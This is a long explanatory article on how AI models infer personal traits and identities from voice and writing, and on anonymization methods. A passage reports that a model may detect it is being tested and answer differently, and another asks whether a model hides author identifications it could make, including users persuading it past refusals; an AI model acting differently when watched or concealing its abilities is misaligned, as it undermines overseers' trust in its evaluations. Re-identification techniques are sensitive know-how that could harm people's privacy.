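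In another *VoxSafeBench* test, two voices read the same description of their qualifications, and the model had to choose which candidate suited a job better. The bias score was the percentage of answers that followed a stereotype minus the percentage that went against it. For jobs mostly held by women, Gemini 3 Flash scored +44.8, strongly favoring the female voice. Across all models, adding an option to treat the candidates equally cut the average bias from 14.5 to 8.9, so part of the bias came from forcing a choice.

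### Does the model not know, or not say?

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices, according to the model's August 2024 system card. The model was also supposed to refuse to guess at things a voice can't reveal, such as how intelligent someone is, and to hedge its answers about traits such as accent. EU law also restricts some biometric categorization and emotion recognition.

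GPT-4o's audio version still refused unusually often in 2026 tests. In *VoxSafeBench*, it refused 44.7% of questions about education, health, income, social status and weight, compared with 4.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.3% for the open model Qwen3-Omni. Its refusal rate didn't closely match how sensitive a trait is, since it refused 98% of questions about income and 92% about weight, but only 11% about health.

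These refusals make accuracy scores easy to misread, because *HearSay* counts a refusal as a wrong answer. GPT-4o-Audio refused every question about weight, so its 0% score there doesn't show what it could have inferred. On sex, it refused 63% of the time and answered correctly 4% of the time. About one in eight of its remaining answers was correct, far below the half expected from guessing. Many of those answers were probably evasions that the automated judge didn't recognize as refusals.

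Scoring only the answered questions is fairer, but it can leave very little data. GPT-4o-Audio's 50% score on income in *VoxSafeBench* seems to be based on about ten answers.

Refusals can hide an ability that a different question reveals. In *HearSay*, GPT-4o-Audio refused more than half the time and named the right accent for only 6% of clips. In *VoxSafeBench*, it correctly distinguished native from non-native accents 80.5% of the time. GPT-4o-Audio can evidently detect accents, although the *VoxSafeBench* task is much easier and *HearSay*'s appendix lists a smaller version of the model.

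Instructions can also change what a model says without changing what it can detect. *HearSay* added a short note to the prompt telling six models to respect privacy and avoid speculating about sensitive traits. Their average refusal rate rose from 28% to almost 100% for questions about the speaker's income, but stayed at about 1% for questions about the speaker's sex. A company can therefore suppress some answers by adding such a note, but anyone who runs an open model can leave it out.

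A model may detect a trait in a speaker's voice without mentioning it. *VoxSafeBench* found that Qwen3-Omni recognized a child's voice in 90% of clips when asked directly. But when a question such as how to use a power drill was asked in a child's voice, the model took the speaker's age into account only 0.5% of the time, even with a reminder that the speaker and setting might matter.

Researchers could use linear probes to look for a trait in an open model's internal activations, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did for text, but outsiders can only study a closed model's answers. The closed models in these two studies are at least a generation behind the current ones, so their failures don't show that today's models would fail too.

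### Recognizing a voice

Speaker recognition works much like the recognition of typing rhythm, with a neural network that converts each recording into a vector. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, average the vectors from a person's known recordings and compare the result with a new recording by *cosine similarity*:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is near 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, which suggests the same speaker.

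On unaltered audiobook recordings, their system had an equal error rate of 0.4% for men and 8.8% for women, an average of 4.6%. The test had only 40 speakers, and the network had trained on 921, so these error rates don't measure how well the best current systems work. Audiobook readers also speak clearly and may use the same microphone throughout, which makes them easier to match than someone talking into a phone on a bus.

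This method can match a new recording to a known one, but it can't identify someone whose voice isn't in the collection. Even when the voice is there, false matches accumulate as they do with typing. At the 4.6% threshold, a search through 100,000 voices would produce about 4,600 false matches.

People with public recordings are easier to identify by voice, because an observer could compare an anonymous clip with podcasts or lectures whose speakers are known. A chatbot company could also compare its own users' recordings to link a new account to an old one.

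Audio language models are much worse than dedicated systems at recognizing who is speaking. In one *VoxSafeBench* test with 18 real speakers, someone told the model a secret, and then either the same person or an impostor asked for it. Gemini 3 Pro responded correctly in 77% of English cases, but it revealed the secret to about 36% of impostors. Most open models were right about half the time, no better than chance. Some models may have detected the change of voice and answered anyway.

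### Pauses and interruptions

A *full-duplex* voice model listens while it speaks, so its input includes timing, which a text model normally lacks. It receives the user's silences as they happen, along with any interruption or "mm-hm" while it is speaking.

Many voice systems instead take turns. A separate detector triggers the model's reply after a silence of, say, half a second. *People Making Conversation* (Bastani and Modarressi, 2026) compared the two approaches at pauses in real conversations where the human listener had stayed silent and the speaker had then continued. GPT Realtime, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Grok Voice, which used silence detectors in the main test, stayed silent at no more than 2% of the pauses. Two full-duplex models, PersonaPlex and Moshi, stayed silent at 22% and 39%, respectively.

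When Bastani and Modarressi made GPT Realtime's detector wait 500 milliseconds instead of 300, the model started talking during 17% of pauses, down from 26%. A slow speaker could therefore be interrupted more often even if the model has inferred nothing about them.

Full-duplex models must also work out what a sound means for the conversation. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists eight actions such a model needs, including waiting while the user thinks, ignoring speech that isn't meant for it and stopping when the user interrupts. In its tests, the paper classes Gemini Live, GPT Realtime and Grok Voice as full-duplex too, so the boundary between the designs isn't settled.

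A model with this input could in principle notice that a user hesitates before questions about money or interrupts when annoyed. But these studies measured how models take part in a conversation, not which traits they infer from its timing. Pauses are also as ambiguous in speech as they are in typing.

The two full-duplex models also retained little of what they had heard, correctly answering only 17% to 22% of questions about the preceding half-minute to two minutes. The turn-taking systems, which received most of that history as text, answered 41% to 60% correctly. The models differ in other ways, but the result is a reason to doubt that these two could build a detailed picture of someone from a long call.

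### Disguising a voice

Voice anonymization changes who seems to be speaking while keeping the words. A typical system separates a recording into its linguistic content, its pitch and a vector representing the speaker's voice. It then replaces that vector with one for another speaker, real or artificial, and generates new audio. Other systems transcribe the speech and have a synthetic voice read the transcript.

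The VoicePrivacy Challenge is a series of competitions that test such systems. It assumes an attacker who has known recordings of each speaker and a copy of the anonymization software. The attacker anonymizes the known recordings too and trains a recognition system on anonymized speech. The table shows results from the 2024 round. An equal error rate of 50% would mean that the attacker was only guessing, and guessing among the four emotions would score 25%.

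| Recording | Equal error rate | Words transcribed wrongly | Emotion recognized correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71% |
| Converted to another voice | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| Random mix of conversion and resynthesis | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| Transcribed and read by a synthetic voice | 49.5% | 3.8% | 31% |

Transcribing and resynthesizing speech hid the speaker's identity almost completely, but it also removed nearly all the emotion. That loss hardly matters to someone dictating a question about council services, but it does matter to a call center that wants to detect angry customers.

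Some of the protection was weaker than it looked. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) invited teams to attack seven of the systems, including the random mix. The best attackers lowered the equal error rates by 7 to 18 percentage points, a relative drop of 25% to 44%. The best anonymization systems still kept the rate above 25%, so they make matches unreliable but don't prevent them.

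Accent, rhythm and speaking style can remain after software anonymises a voice. *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, 2026) tested one 2024 anonymisation system with two ways of comparing speakers. The equal error rate, which is lower when speakers are recognised more accurately, was 35.9% when the comparison relied mainly on the tone of the voice and 22.1% when it relied on features such as rhythm and accent.

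In recordings of 130 people with 13 English accents, an accent classifier identified the right accent 57% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 28% after one system anonymized the recordings, 10% after another, and 8%, the same as random guessing, after a third.

Bakari and colleagues warn that the protection is uneven. Under the system that scored 8%, the classifier still recognized 56% of Canadians but nobody from Scotland, Ireland or Hong Kong. This doesn't necessarily expose Canadians, because if the software makes most people sound North American, a classifier that labels many of them Canadian will be right about the real Canadians by default. The 28% system is more worrying because it left 62% of English and 41% of Scottish accents recognizable.

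Researchers are also developing anonymization for live conversation. *LiveAnon* (2026) converts every speaker to the same target voice, using a three-second sample of that voice. It reports results separately under the 2024 and 2026 VoicePrivacy challenge rules because the newer attacker is stronger. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 challenge evaluation plan* (2026) describes an attacker already trained on a massive amount of converted speech. It also adds a test in which one system must handle French, Spanish, English and German.

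These methods are designed to preserve the speaker's words, so they don't hide what the wording reveals. One team in the attacker challenge trained its system on text alone, although it broke the rules by using an undeclared language model. The audiobook data would be a poor test of this approach, because the words are the book author's and could reveal which book someone was reading rather than how they talk. Chatbot users choose their own words, so a model could still infer everything from a disguised recording that it could from a transcript. For example, the skip message would still mention a mum, her chair and the council even if the voice were perfectly disguised.

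## Where does the ability come from, and do models use it unasked?

A language model can infer that the writer of the skip message is probably British even if nobody trained it to guess where people live. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word (strictly, the next token) of a text, and the next word depends on who is writing. Take the start of an invented sentence:

> We watched the football at my mum's on Sunday and it went to

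A British writer probably means soccer, so the next word could well be "penalties". An American writer probably means American football, and "overtime" is more likely. A model that isn't sure which of the two is writing has to combine both predictions:

P(next word) = P(British) × P(next word if British) + P(American) × P(next word if American)

Suppose the British writer would continue with "penalties" 60% of the time and the American 2%. If the model ignores "mum" and treats the two writers as equally likely, it gives "penalties" a probability of 31%. If it uses "mum" to estimate a 95% chance that the writer is British, the probability rises to 57%.

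For each word, the training process calculates a penalty of −log₂(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If that word is "penalties", using "mum" as a clue lowers the penalty from 1.69 bits to 0.81. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over a huge amount of text, so the model gradually gets better at using such clues without anyone having to label text with the writer's nationality.

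The same goes for age, opinions and habits. A fifteen-year-old and a retired judge would finish a complaint about a parking fine differently. Someone who has just argued for lower taxes will probably use different words about welfare than someone who has just argued for higher taxes. A writer who has left out three apostrophes will probably leave out a fourth. *Truesight* makes the same point in terms of compression: the shortest description of a text probably includes a description of its author.

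Training only rewards inferences that help predict words. Knowing the writer's sex hardly changes the likely next word of a question about Linux, and the subject of a text often predicts its wording better than any fact about the writer. Training therefore explains why models can infer traits, but it doesn't imply that they build a full profile of everyone they talk to. Names are a special case because web pages often print the author's name next to the text, so a model that learns to predict bylines learns to identify authors directly.

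### Early reports from base models

A *base model* has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had the further training that turns it into a chatbot. Some of the first striking reports of author identification came from people with access to the base version of GPT-4. One tester gave it a comment from the forum LessWrong, followed by the words "comment by". The model assigned a probability of about 92% to the next word being "Gwern", the pseudonym of a writer who had posted more than 11,000 comments there.

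For a comment by someone else on the same page, the model gave the right name a probability of only about 6%. That was still about 1,100 times the probability it gave that name after Gwern's comment, so the text supplied roughly 10 bits of evidence about its author. A weaker base model with the same training cutoff gave both names far lower probabilities, which suggests that the ability depends on more than how recent the training text is.

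Two comments are too few to show how often this works, and Gwern was unusually easy to identify. Still, the model named people just by continuing a page. In another early report, the researcher Eric Drexler used the GPT-4 base model as a writing assistant by having it simulate a conversation about his draft. The simulated assistant repeatedly named Drexler as the draft's author.

### What models encode about a user

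Researchers have also looked inside models to see what the models infer about a user. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained linear probes on Llama 2 Chat, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They couldn't find real chats with the labels they needed, so they generated 13,900 conversations by having GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status.

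At the end of each conversation they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and trained the probes on the model's activations at the sentence's last token. They held back a fifth of the conversations for testing. On those, the best probes were right 98% of the time about age group, 97% about socioeconomic status, 96% about education and 94% about gender.

To find out whether the model used this information, Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on activations at the end of the user's own message. Each probe gives a direction in the space of activations, such as from low to high status. They pushed the model along that direction while it wrote its answer:

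new activation = old activation + N × direction

For each trait, researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it and generated two answers to each, with the trait pushed in opposite directions. GPT-4 correctly matched each answer to its direction 93% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of the changes would have misled a user. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the model originally listed both direct and connecting flights. With the user's status set to low, its answer stated that there were no direct flights. Under the same setting, a request for a ten-day Maldives itinerary produced an eight-day one.

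The experiment shows that the model can adapt its answers to something like a user's status or gender. It doesn't show how often the model infers these traits in ordinary chats, because the researchers produced the effect by intervening in the model. The probes' high accuracy doesn't settle this either, because the researchers had told the role-playing models to make each conversation reflect the user's trait, which made the synthetic chats unusually easy to classify.

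*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reanalyzes the same conversations with a simple classifier that counts words and short strings of letters and uses no language model. From the user's messages alone, the classifier scored 0.91 to 0.98, almost as high as the probes, and slightly higher than them on education. Chen and colleagues found that their probes were more accurate in later layers and took this as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text. The reanalysis doesn't prove that they were, but it removes most of the reason to treat the probes' 94% to 98% accuracy as evidence of a detailed internal picture of the user.

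Chen and colleagues also tried the probes on 19 real people, who asked the chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the probes were right 78% of the time on average across age, gender and education. But all 19 participants had at least a college degree, nearly all were certainly aged 18 to 64, and 11 were women. Always answering "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time. That comparison is a little harsh, because the probes had no information about the makeup of the group, but 78% in such a uniform group is weak evidence that they could distinguish between people.

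The probes' mistakes are more informative. The model kept suggesting dresses to one man, whom the probes had classified as female. A woman got better answers after she set her gender to male. In such cases, the probes seem to have detected something that affected the replies, even when it was wrong about the person.

The best probes that Neplenbroek and colleagues trained on real conversations were much weaker, with F1 scores of about 70 on balanced pairs. The researchers used different models, but the difference in the chats probably matters more, because real people rarely write as if told to make their gender obvious.

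Researchers can also trace a single inference to individual neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) includes a test in which a made-up user describes lifting heavy weights at the gym, and the model has to fill in the user's gender in a Wikipedia-style fact box. The neurons involved in such answers included one associated with references to gender identity and pronouns. The test helps explain how a stereotype leads to a guess, but it doesn't show whether the model would make that guess unprompted, because the fact box forces it to state a gender.

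### Does the user's identity change the advice?

If models act on what they infer, two people who ask the same question should sometimes get different answers. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested this in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, using the PRISM conversations, whose users had described themselves in a survey. The researchers placed each conversation before an unrelated question, as if the same user then asked it. The questions were about medical symptoms, legal rights, US government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. They were written so that the right answer wouldn't depend on who was asking.

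One study tested Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 32 billion. In some subject areas, the models' answers differed significantly between Black and white users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-white users than to white users with the same qualifications. Older users were less likely than younger users with the same symptoms to be advised to see a doctor.

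A statistically significant difference can be small. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. For yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues measured the probability of "yes", so a shift from 51% to 53% could count as significant even though the model's most likely answer stayed the same. They also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a slight influence has the most effect. They didn't separate the effect of a user's phrasing from that of the subject, or from anything the user had stated about themselves.

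The bias also wasn't consistent between models. Llama 3 and Qwen3 tended to favor the same groups on medical questions (a correlation of 0.68) and political questions (0.81). But on legal questions the correlation was −0.52, so a group that got more favorable answers from one model tended to get less favorable ones from the other.

Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated the experiment to measure the differences. They recorded three open models' actual answers to 50 questions in each area and added 26,521 conversations from a second collection. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. In the other areas, belonging to a different group changed at most two answers in 50.

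Differences between individual conversations were far larger. Depending on which conversation came first, the recommended salary could vary by up to $20,000, and the share of "yes" answers in the other areas by up to 50 percentage points. To compare the influence of topic with that of demographics, the researchers took pairs of PRISM users and measured how far apart their recommended salaries were. These are the average differences for Gemma 3 12B:

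| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

A different topic adds $173 to $194 to the gap, while a different demographic group adds only $4 to $25. But most of the gap remains even when topic and group are both the same. The topic labels for PRISM are broad (22 topics and a category for everything else), so much of the variation must come from finer details of what people discussed and how they wrote.

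With the second collection's much finer labels, topic and the other measured features together accounted for 78% of the variation in Llama 3.1's salary recommendations. Earlier talk of luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while talk of a tight budget or a job search lowered it. These shifts are hard to defend as sensible personalization, because each question already stated the job, the place and the person's experience. Other effects were stranger. For example, users who had discussed pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor.

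A model can treat groups differently without inferring who belongs to them. Younger PRISM users talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. Preventing the model from inferring age wouldn't remove that effect. But topic is only part of the explanation, since including it in the analysis reduced the influence of demographic features by only about 15%. Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried telling the models not to base advice on any characteristics of the user, but this worked only for political questions.

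Both experiments added a question to an unrelated conversation, and neither tested a leading commercial model. They provide good evidence that earlier chat affects a model's later advice even when nobody asks the model to use it, but much weaker evidence that the model first infers the user's sex or ethnicity and then acts on it.

Dialect is a stronger cue than most of what these conversations contained. Kearney and colleagues cite a study by Hofmann and colleagues (2024) in which models tended to give criminal defendants harsher sentences when the defendants' tweets were in African American English rather than standard American English. But another study they cite found no significant difference between the two dialects in which places to live or universities models recommended.

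Evidence about English proficiency is less direct. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024), who found that models answered less accurately when the context included a biography of someone with weaker English, less education or a home outside the United States. The biographies gave the models this information, so the result shows how models use it but not whether they would infer it from a few grammatical mistakes.

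A model may give a worse answer even when it has the information needed for a better one. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) reports that identity cues changed Llama 3.3 70B's answers, while its internal factual knowledge stayed much the same. A user who gets a poor answer could therefore get a better one from the same model by leaving out the cue.

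### When a model won't name the author

Tests that rely on a model's answers can also miss what it can infer. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, several people who had tested Opus 4.7 on their own writing found the new model worse at naming them. One, who has only a small online presence, used prompts as close as possible to those that had worked before. Opus 4.8 refused much more often, and when it guessed, it never gave the right name. Opus 4.8 had identified another tester from 500 words of an unpublished post, but in a later test that person needed four turns of persuasion to get any guesses, and the first twenty names were all wrong.

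Anthropic may have trained the model to suppress such guesses, the model may have lost some of the ability, or it may have become more honest about being unsure. These anecdotes aren't enough to distinguish the three explanations, but a controlled test of a later model helps.

Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when they ran it through Claude Code, but for only 14 when they used the API. They then compared two prompts on 500 of the comments, using both Claude Code and the API. The long prompt, taken from their main tests, asks for a best answer even if the model is unsure. The short one only asks which Reddit user wrote the comment. The table leaves out a few requests that were blocked or didn't fit a category.

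| Prompt and route | Named an account | Named the right account | Refused | Answered that it couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt, API | 480 | 181 | 16 | 2 |
| Long prompt, Claude Code | 291 | 145 | 199 | 9 |
| Short prompt, API | 296 | 157 | 77 | 126 |
| Short prompt, Claude Code | 34 | 22 | 443 | 23 |

Fable 5.2 identified 4% of these authors with the short prompt in Claude Code and 36% with the long prompt through the API, so testing only the first setup would understate its ability. The sample contains extra comments from accounts the model knows well, so neither figure applies to Reddit in general. Both tests used the same model and comments, so lost ability can't explain the gap. Refusals were much more common in Claude Code, even though the researchers had replaced its system prompt with their own, switched off its tools and removed the account's email address. The paper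 doesn't establish why.

Some of the refusals prevented wrong guesses. With the long prompt, Fable 5.2 named 189 fewer accounts through Claude Code than through the API but got only 36 fewer right, so about four in five of the missing names would have been wrong. With the short prompt, it named 262 fewer accounts and got 135 fewer right, so about half of the missing names would have been wrong.

The model's explanations fit the first case better than the second. In 422 of its 443 refusals to the short prompt in Claude Code, it mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person, and in only six did it mention privacy. The risk of that harm is a good reason to withhold a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right. But Fable 5.2 also refused in Claude Code when the writer was familiar to it, and it is usually right about very familiar accounts. Through the API, by contrast, when it said it couldn't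 tell, the writer was usually a less familiar one, as one would expect from honest uncertainty.

A model may also infer from a prompt that someone is testing it, and then answer differently than it would in ordinary use. According to *Truesight*, a model that can infer who is asking and why already has some of what this requires.

Suppression is a plausible explanation for Opus 4.8's refusals, but it doesn't easily explain the wrong names. Greater caution could also account for some of the refusals. Some users thought the model had become less capable overall, since it also did worse than Opus 4.7 on some unrelated benchmarks. If it did lose the ability to identify authors, the loss didn't carry over to Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, which both identify many authors through the API. Even Opus 4.7 had been inconsistent, and people who tried to reproduce the same result had very different success rates.

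A better test would depend less on whether the model agrees to answer. *Truesight* recommends making the model choose from a fixed list, or measuring the probability it gives to each option. If Opus 4.8 gave the right name a high probability while refusing to state it, that would suggest it was withholding the answer. If it spread the probability over several plausible people, the refusal would look like uncertainty. If it did no better than chance on texts that Opus 4.7 could attribute under the same conditions, it would probably have lost the ability. Persuading the model over several turns is a poorer test, because the persuasion can contain clues about the author or steer the model towards a particular group.

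## Can users hide what their writing reveals?

Users can hide a clue only if they know it is there. To test whether people notice such clues, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 American adults short comments from SynthPAI, the collection of comments by fictional people. Each comment contained enough evidence for a model to infer one of eight traits, such as location or occupation. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each trait, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

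Participants recognized the inferable trait 48% of the time. Wang and colleagues compare this with 40% for random guessing, because two of the five answers counted as right. But the neutral middle answer always counted as wrong, and someone who avoided it and otherwise guessed at random would have scored 50%. Participants did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%), and more frequent chatbot users did no better. Participants also often expected inferences that a comment didn't support. Someone with these expectations could remove a harmless detail and leave the revealing one.

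People who try to guard their data may not be hard to profile. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson had 262 people use a simulated social network for at least five minutes. Most described themselves as very protective of their data. For the 218 who received a report, GPT-4o guessed sex correctly 78% of the time, in a group split almost evenly between men and women. It guessed the age bracket correctly only 43% of the time. Roughly half the participants were probably aged 27 to 45, so always guessing that bracket would have been right more often, if the study used the same brackets as its pilot tests. Afterwards, 57% of participants expected to think more carefully about what they do online, but the study didn't check whether they did.

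### Deleting a clue, and staying silent

In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, the prior odds that a user lived in Britain were 1 to 9, and the spelling "neighbours" had a likelihood ratio of 9. Suppose the message also mentions "the council", an independent clue with an invented likelihood ratio of 3. Together the two clues give

1/9 × 9 × 3 = 3

or odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If the writer avoids the spelling by putting "the people next door", the odds fall to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. That is a big improvement, but the observer still thinks Britain two and a half times as likely as before reading the message. If the writer removes only the weaker clue, the probability is 50%.

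Adding a false clue can be more effective than deleting a real one. On the same figures, "neighbors" has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9, so the probability would drop below 4%. This works only while few people do it, because an observer who expects disguises will give the spelling less weight.

Leaving something out can also be evidence. Suppose a chatbot asks users their age, 10% of them are minors, and 80% of minors but only 20% of adults decline to answer. Declining has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it raises the probability that a user is a minor from 10% to about 31%. The same estimate applies to an adult who declines on principle. If adults declined as often as minors, declining would reveal nothing about age, so each person's privacy depends partly on what other people do.

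### Redaction

The simplest tools search a text for names, addresses, dates and similar details, then delete them or replace them with labels. This barely affects inferences about traits. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) ran Microsoft's redaction tool on SynthPAI comments and found that a model's accuracy across eight traits fell only from 62% to 61%. On a harder set, where the clues lay in the context, it fell from 78% to 73%. Filtering out self-descriptions has similar limits. After Zaman and Garimella removed them from real ChatGPT histories, a model still identified the user's country 81% of the time.

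A visible redaction can help an observer because it shows where the sensitive detail was and often what kind it was. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that, in a trial of 100 queries, a model recovered 1.53% of the details hidden behind labels and none of those replaced with realistic substitutes. Both rates are low and the trial was small, so this is only slight evidence for using substitutes. The bigger weakness of redaction is that it leaves everything else in place. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that redaction tools give people a misplaced sense of safety, partly because a setting for how much to remove feels like control over the risk.

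### Rewriting by hand

Wang and colleagues also told participants which trait a comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer that trait. Participants succeeded 28% of the time. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple prompt, succeeded 50% of the time. For comments in which the redaction tool Rescriber found something to change, it succeeded 24% of the time when it replaced details with labels and 12% when it made them vaguer.

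An effective rewrite changes the detail that supports the inference. One comment began "MBA felt right", which revealed a master's degree in business. One participant hid the degree by changing "MBA" to "getting my degree", while another deleted a reference to careers but kept "MBA", which still revealed it. ChatGPT made a similar mistake when rewriting a ghost story about the Residenz, a palace in Munich. It wrote "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, so the model could still work out the city. A participant hid the city by changing the palace to a "local ghost story spot" and the monarch to a man.

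The researchers analyzed 124 of the participants' rewrites to compare strategies. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy but worked least often (37%), compared with 63% for deleting, 67% for generalizing and 71% for adding ambiguity. The researchers tried to pick equal numbers of successes and failures, so these rates are higher than they would be for rewrites in general. Only about 14 of the rewrites added ambiguity, which is too few to show that it works better than generalizing or deleting. But it makes sense that paraphrasing worked least often, since saying the same thing in other words usually preserves the clue.

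Outside an experiment, nobody tells users which trait is exposed, so they would probably do worse than 28%.

### Rewriting against a simulated observer

A model can search for the clues that people miss. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) uses one model as an observer and another as an editor. The observer reads the text, guesses the writer's traits and explains each guess. The editor then removes the passages behind those guesses or makes them less specific. The cycle repeats on the new version until the observer can't infer anything more or a fixed number of rounds have passed.

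One example is a comment by someone who walked over after their final exams to see the "left shark thing". The comment names no place, so redaction software finds nothing to remove. A model can connect the phrase with the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, where a dancer in a shark costume became famous. The editor then knows what to change. Three rounds of this feedback lowered the observer's accuracy from 66.3% to 45.3%.

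The original method works best with a capable model, which usually means sending the private text to another company. Smaller models can run on the user's own device, but *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) reports that they are prone to ruining the text when they rewrite it this way. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh trained one, Llama 3.1 8B, for the task. It acts as editor, observer and judge of quality, and no text leaves the device. The table shows its results on two sets of SynthPAI comments. Another model, GLM-5, made the inferences and scored how much of the meaning survived.

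| Version of the text | Traits inferred, ordinary set | Traits inferred, hard set | Meaning kept, ordinary set | Meaning kept, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Microsoft's redaction tool | 61% | 73% | 94% | 90% |
| Method of Staab and colleagues, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | 76% | 68% |
| *GRASP*, best balance | 26% | 38% | 61% | 48% |
| *GRASP*, strongest privacy | 20% | 33% | 42% | 36% |

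The new model hides more than Haiku 4.5 does, but it also changes the text more. At its strongest setting, the sentences still read smoothly but keep less than half of the original meaning, as scored by GLM-5. Haiku 4.5 was a small model from 2025, so the comparison doesn't show that *GRASP* would beat a current leading model.

Protection also varies by trait. On the hard set, the strongest setting cut the observer's accuracy from 89% to 21% on location and from 62% to 12% on occupation. For age and marital status, accuracy only fell from 91% to 53%. Accuracy on gender fell from 100% to 50%, the same as a coin toss, so some of the remaining accuracy may be guesswork. A town or an employer usually appears in a few phrases that an editor can change, while evidence of age may run through everything a person describes.

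A rewrite that misleads one observer may fail against a better one. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh rewarded their model only for making the training observer guess wrong, it learned to reword clues just enough to mislead that observer. GLM-5 still inferred 43% of traits from these rewrites on the hard set, compared with 38% when the training penalized every confident guess, right or wrong. The version rewarded only for wrong guesses also changed the texts less, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers warn users not to treat the output as a guarantee of anonymity.

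### Hiding the name

Staab and colleagues did not study changes to writing style, so their method targets traits. But hiding a person's job, city and projects also helps to hide their name from an observer who would identify them through a web search. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested this on 53 of Anthropic's interview transcripts that an earlier search had matched to a particular person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors.

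Their own system, AURA, first uses a model with web search to list details beyond the usual eight traits that might identify the speaker. It then masks the passages that reveal them, writes several possible replacements for each passage and keeps the one that reveals least. Three models with web search (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) then tried to identify the speakers, and the table gives the range of their results. Each speaker's background was paired with things they said about AI, and "useful content" is the share of these pairings that another model could still recover after the rewriting.

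| Method | Speakers identified, of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction with Presidio, another Microsoft tool | 26–40 | 96% |
| One short request to a model to anonymize the text | 11–18 | 87% |
| One detailed request, also listing what to preserve | 23–33 | 97% |
| Method of Staab and colleagues | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72–76% |

The detailed request hid people less well than the short one, probably because the model kept identifying details along with the useful ones. AURA outperformed Staab and colleagues' method on both measures, so the trade-off isn't fixed. Most of its privacy advantage came from looking for details specific to each speaker. When Li and colleagues limited it to the usual eight traits, the observers identified between 3 and 14 people.

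GPT-5.4 mini identified the most speakers on average. All three observers are older than the current leading models, and they received only the rewritten transcript. An observer who knew how AURA works could look for oddly general passages and try to infer what they replaced, so 0 to 7 is a minimum for what a determined observer might find.

### Disguising the style

Making details vaguer may not hide a writer whom a model recognizes from training. The paraphrasing defense has a model reword the text to make the author harder to recognize. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, asking it to make the author's style less identifiable while preserving content and meaning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the author from a rewrite alone, and the researchers averaged each model's results over the two versions.

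| Texts | Observer | Author named, original | Author named, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Both models | 40.7–41.2% | 14.9–15.6% |
| Journal reviews | Both models | 20.8–23.5% | 14.8–15.2% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

The defense hid nearly two-thirds of the recognizable private reviews but only about a tenth of the papers. A paper's subject, arguments and references point to its authors, and the rewriting was designed to preserve all three. A private reviewer doesn't choose the subject, so more of the evidence of who wrote the review may come from its phrasing. But this can't fully explain the difference, because journal reviewers don't choose their subjects either, and the defense protected their reviews less.

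Paraphrasing helps well-known writers least. Of the 34 stories whose writers Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, it named the writer of 32, and it still named an average of 27.5 after paraphrasing. Writers can't fix this by deleting old posts, because existing models have already learned from them.

The results may also overstate how well rewriting hides everyone else. Claude Fable 5.2 names more authors than either of these observers, but it wasn't tested on the rewritten texts. An observer could also run an author's known writing through the same paraphraser and compare the output with the rewritten texts, much as attackers do with voice anonymization.

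Paraphrasing a text to disguise who wrote it is different from hiding the writer's traits. A paraphrase that turns "my mum can't get her chair past it" into "my mother is unable to pass in her wheelchair" removes some British style but makes her disability plainer. Someone who wants to hide both their name and their traits needs to change the style and the content, and the result will be further from what they meant to say.

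### Text that makes a model refuse

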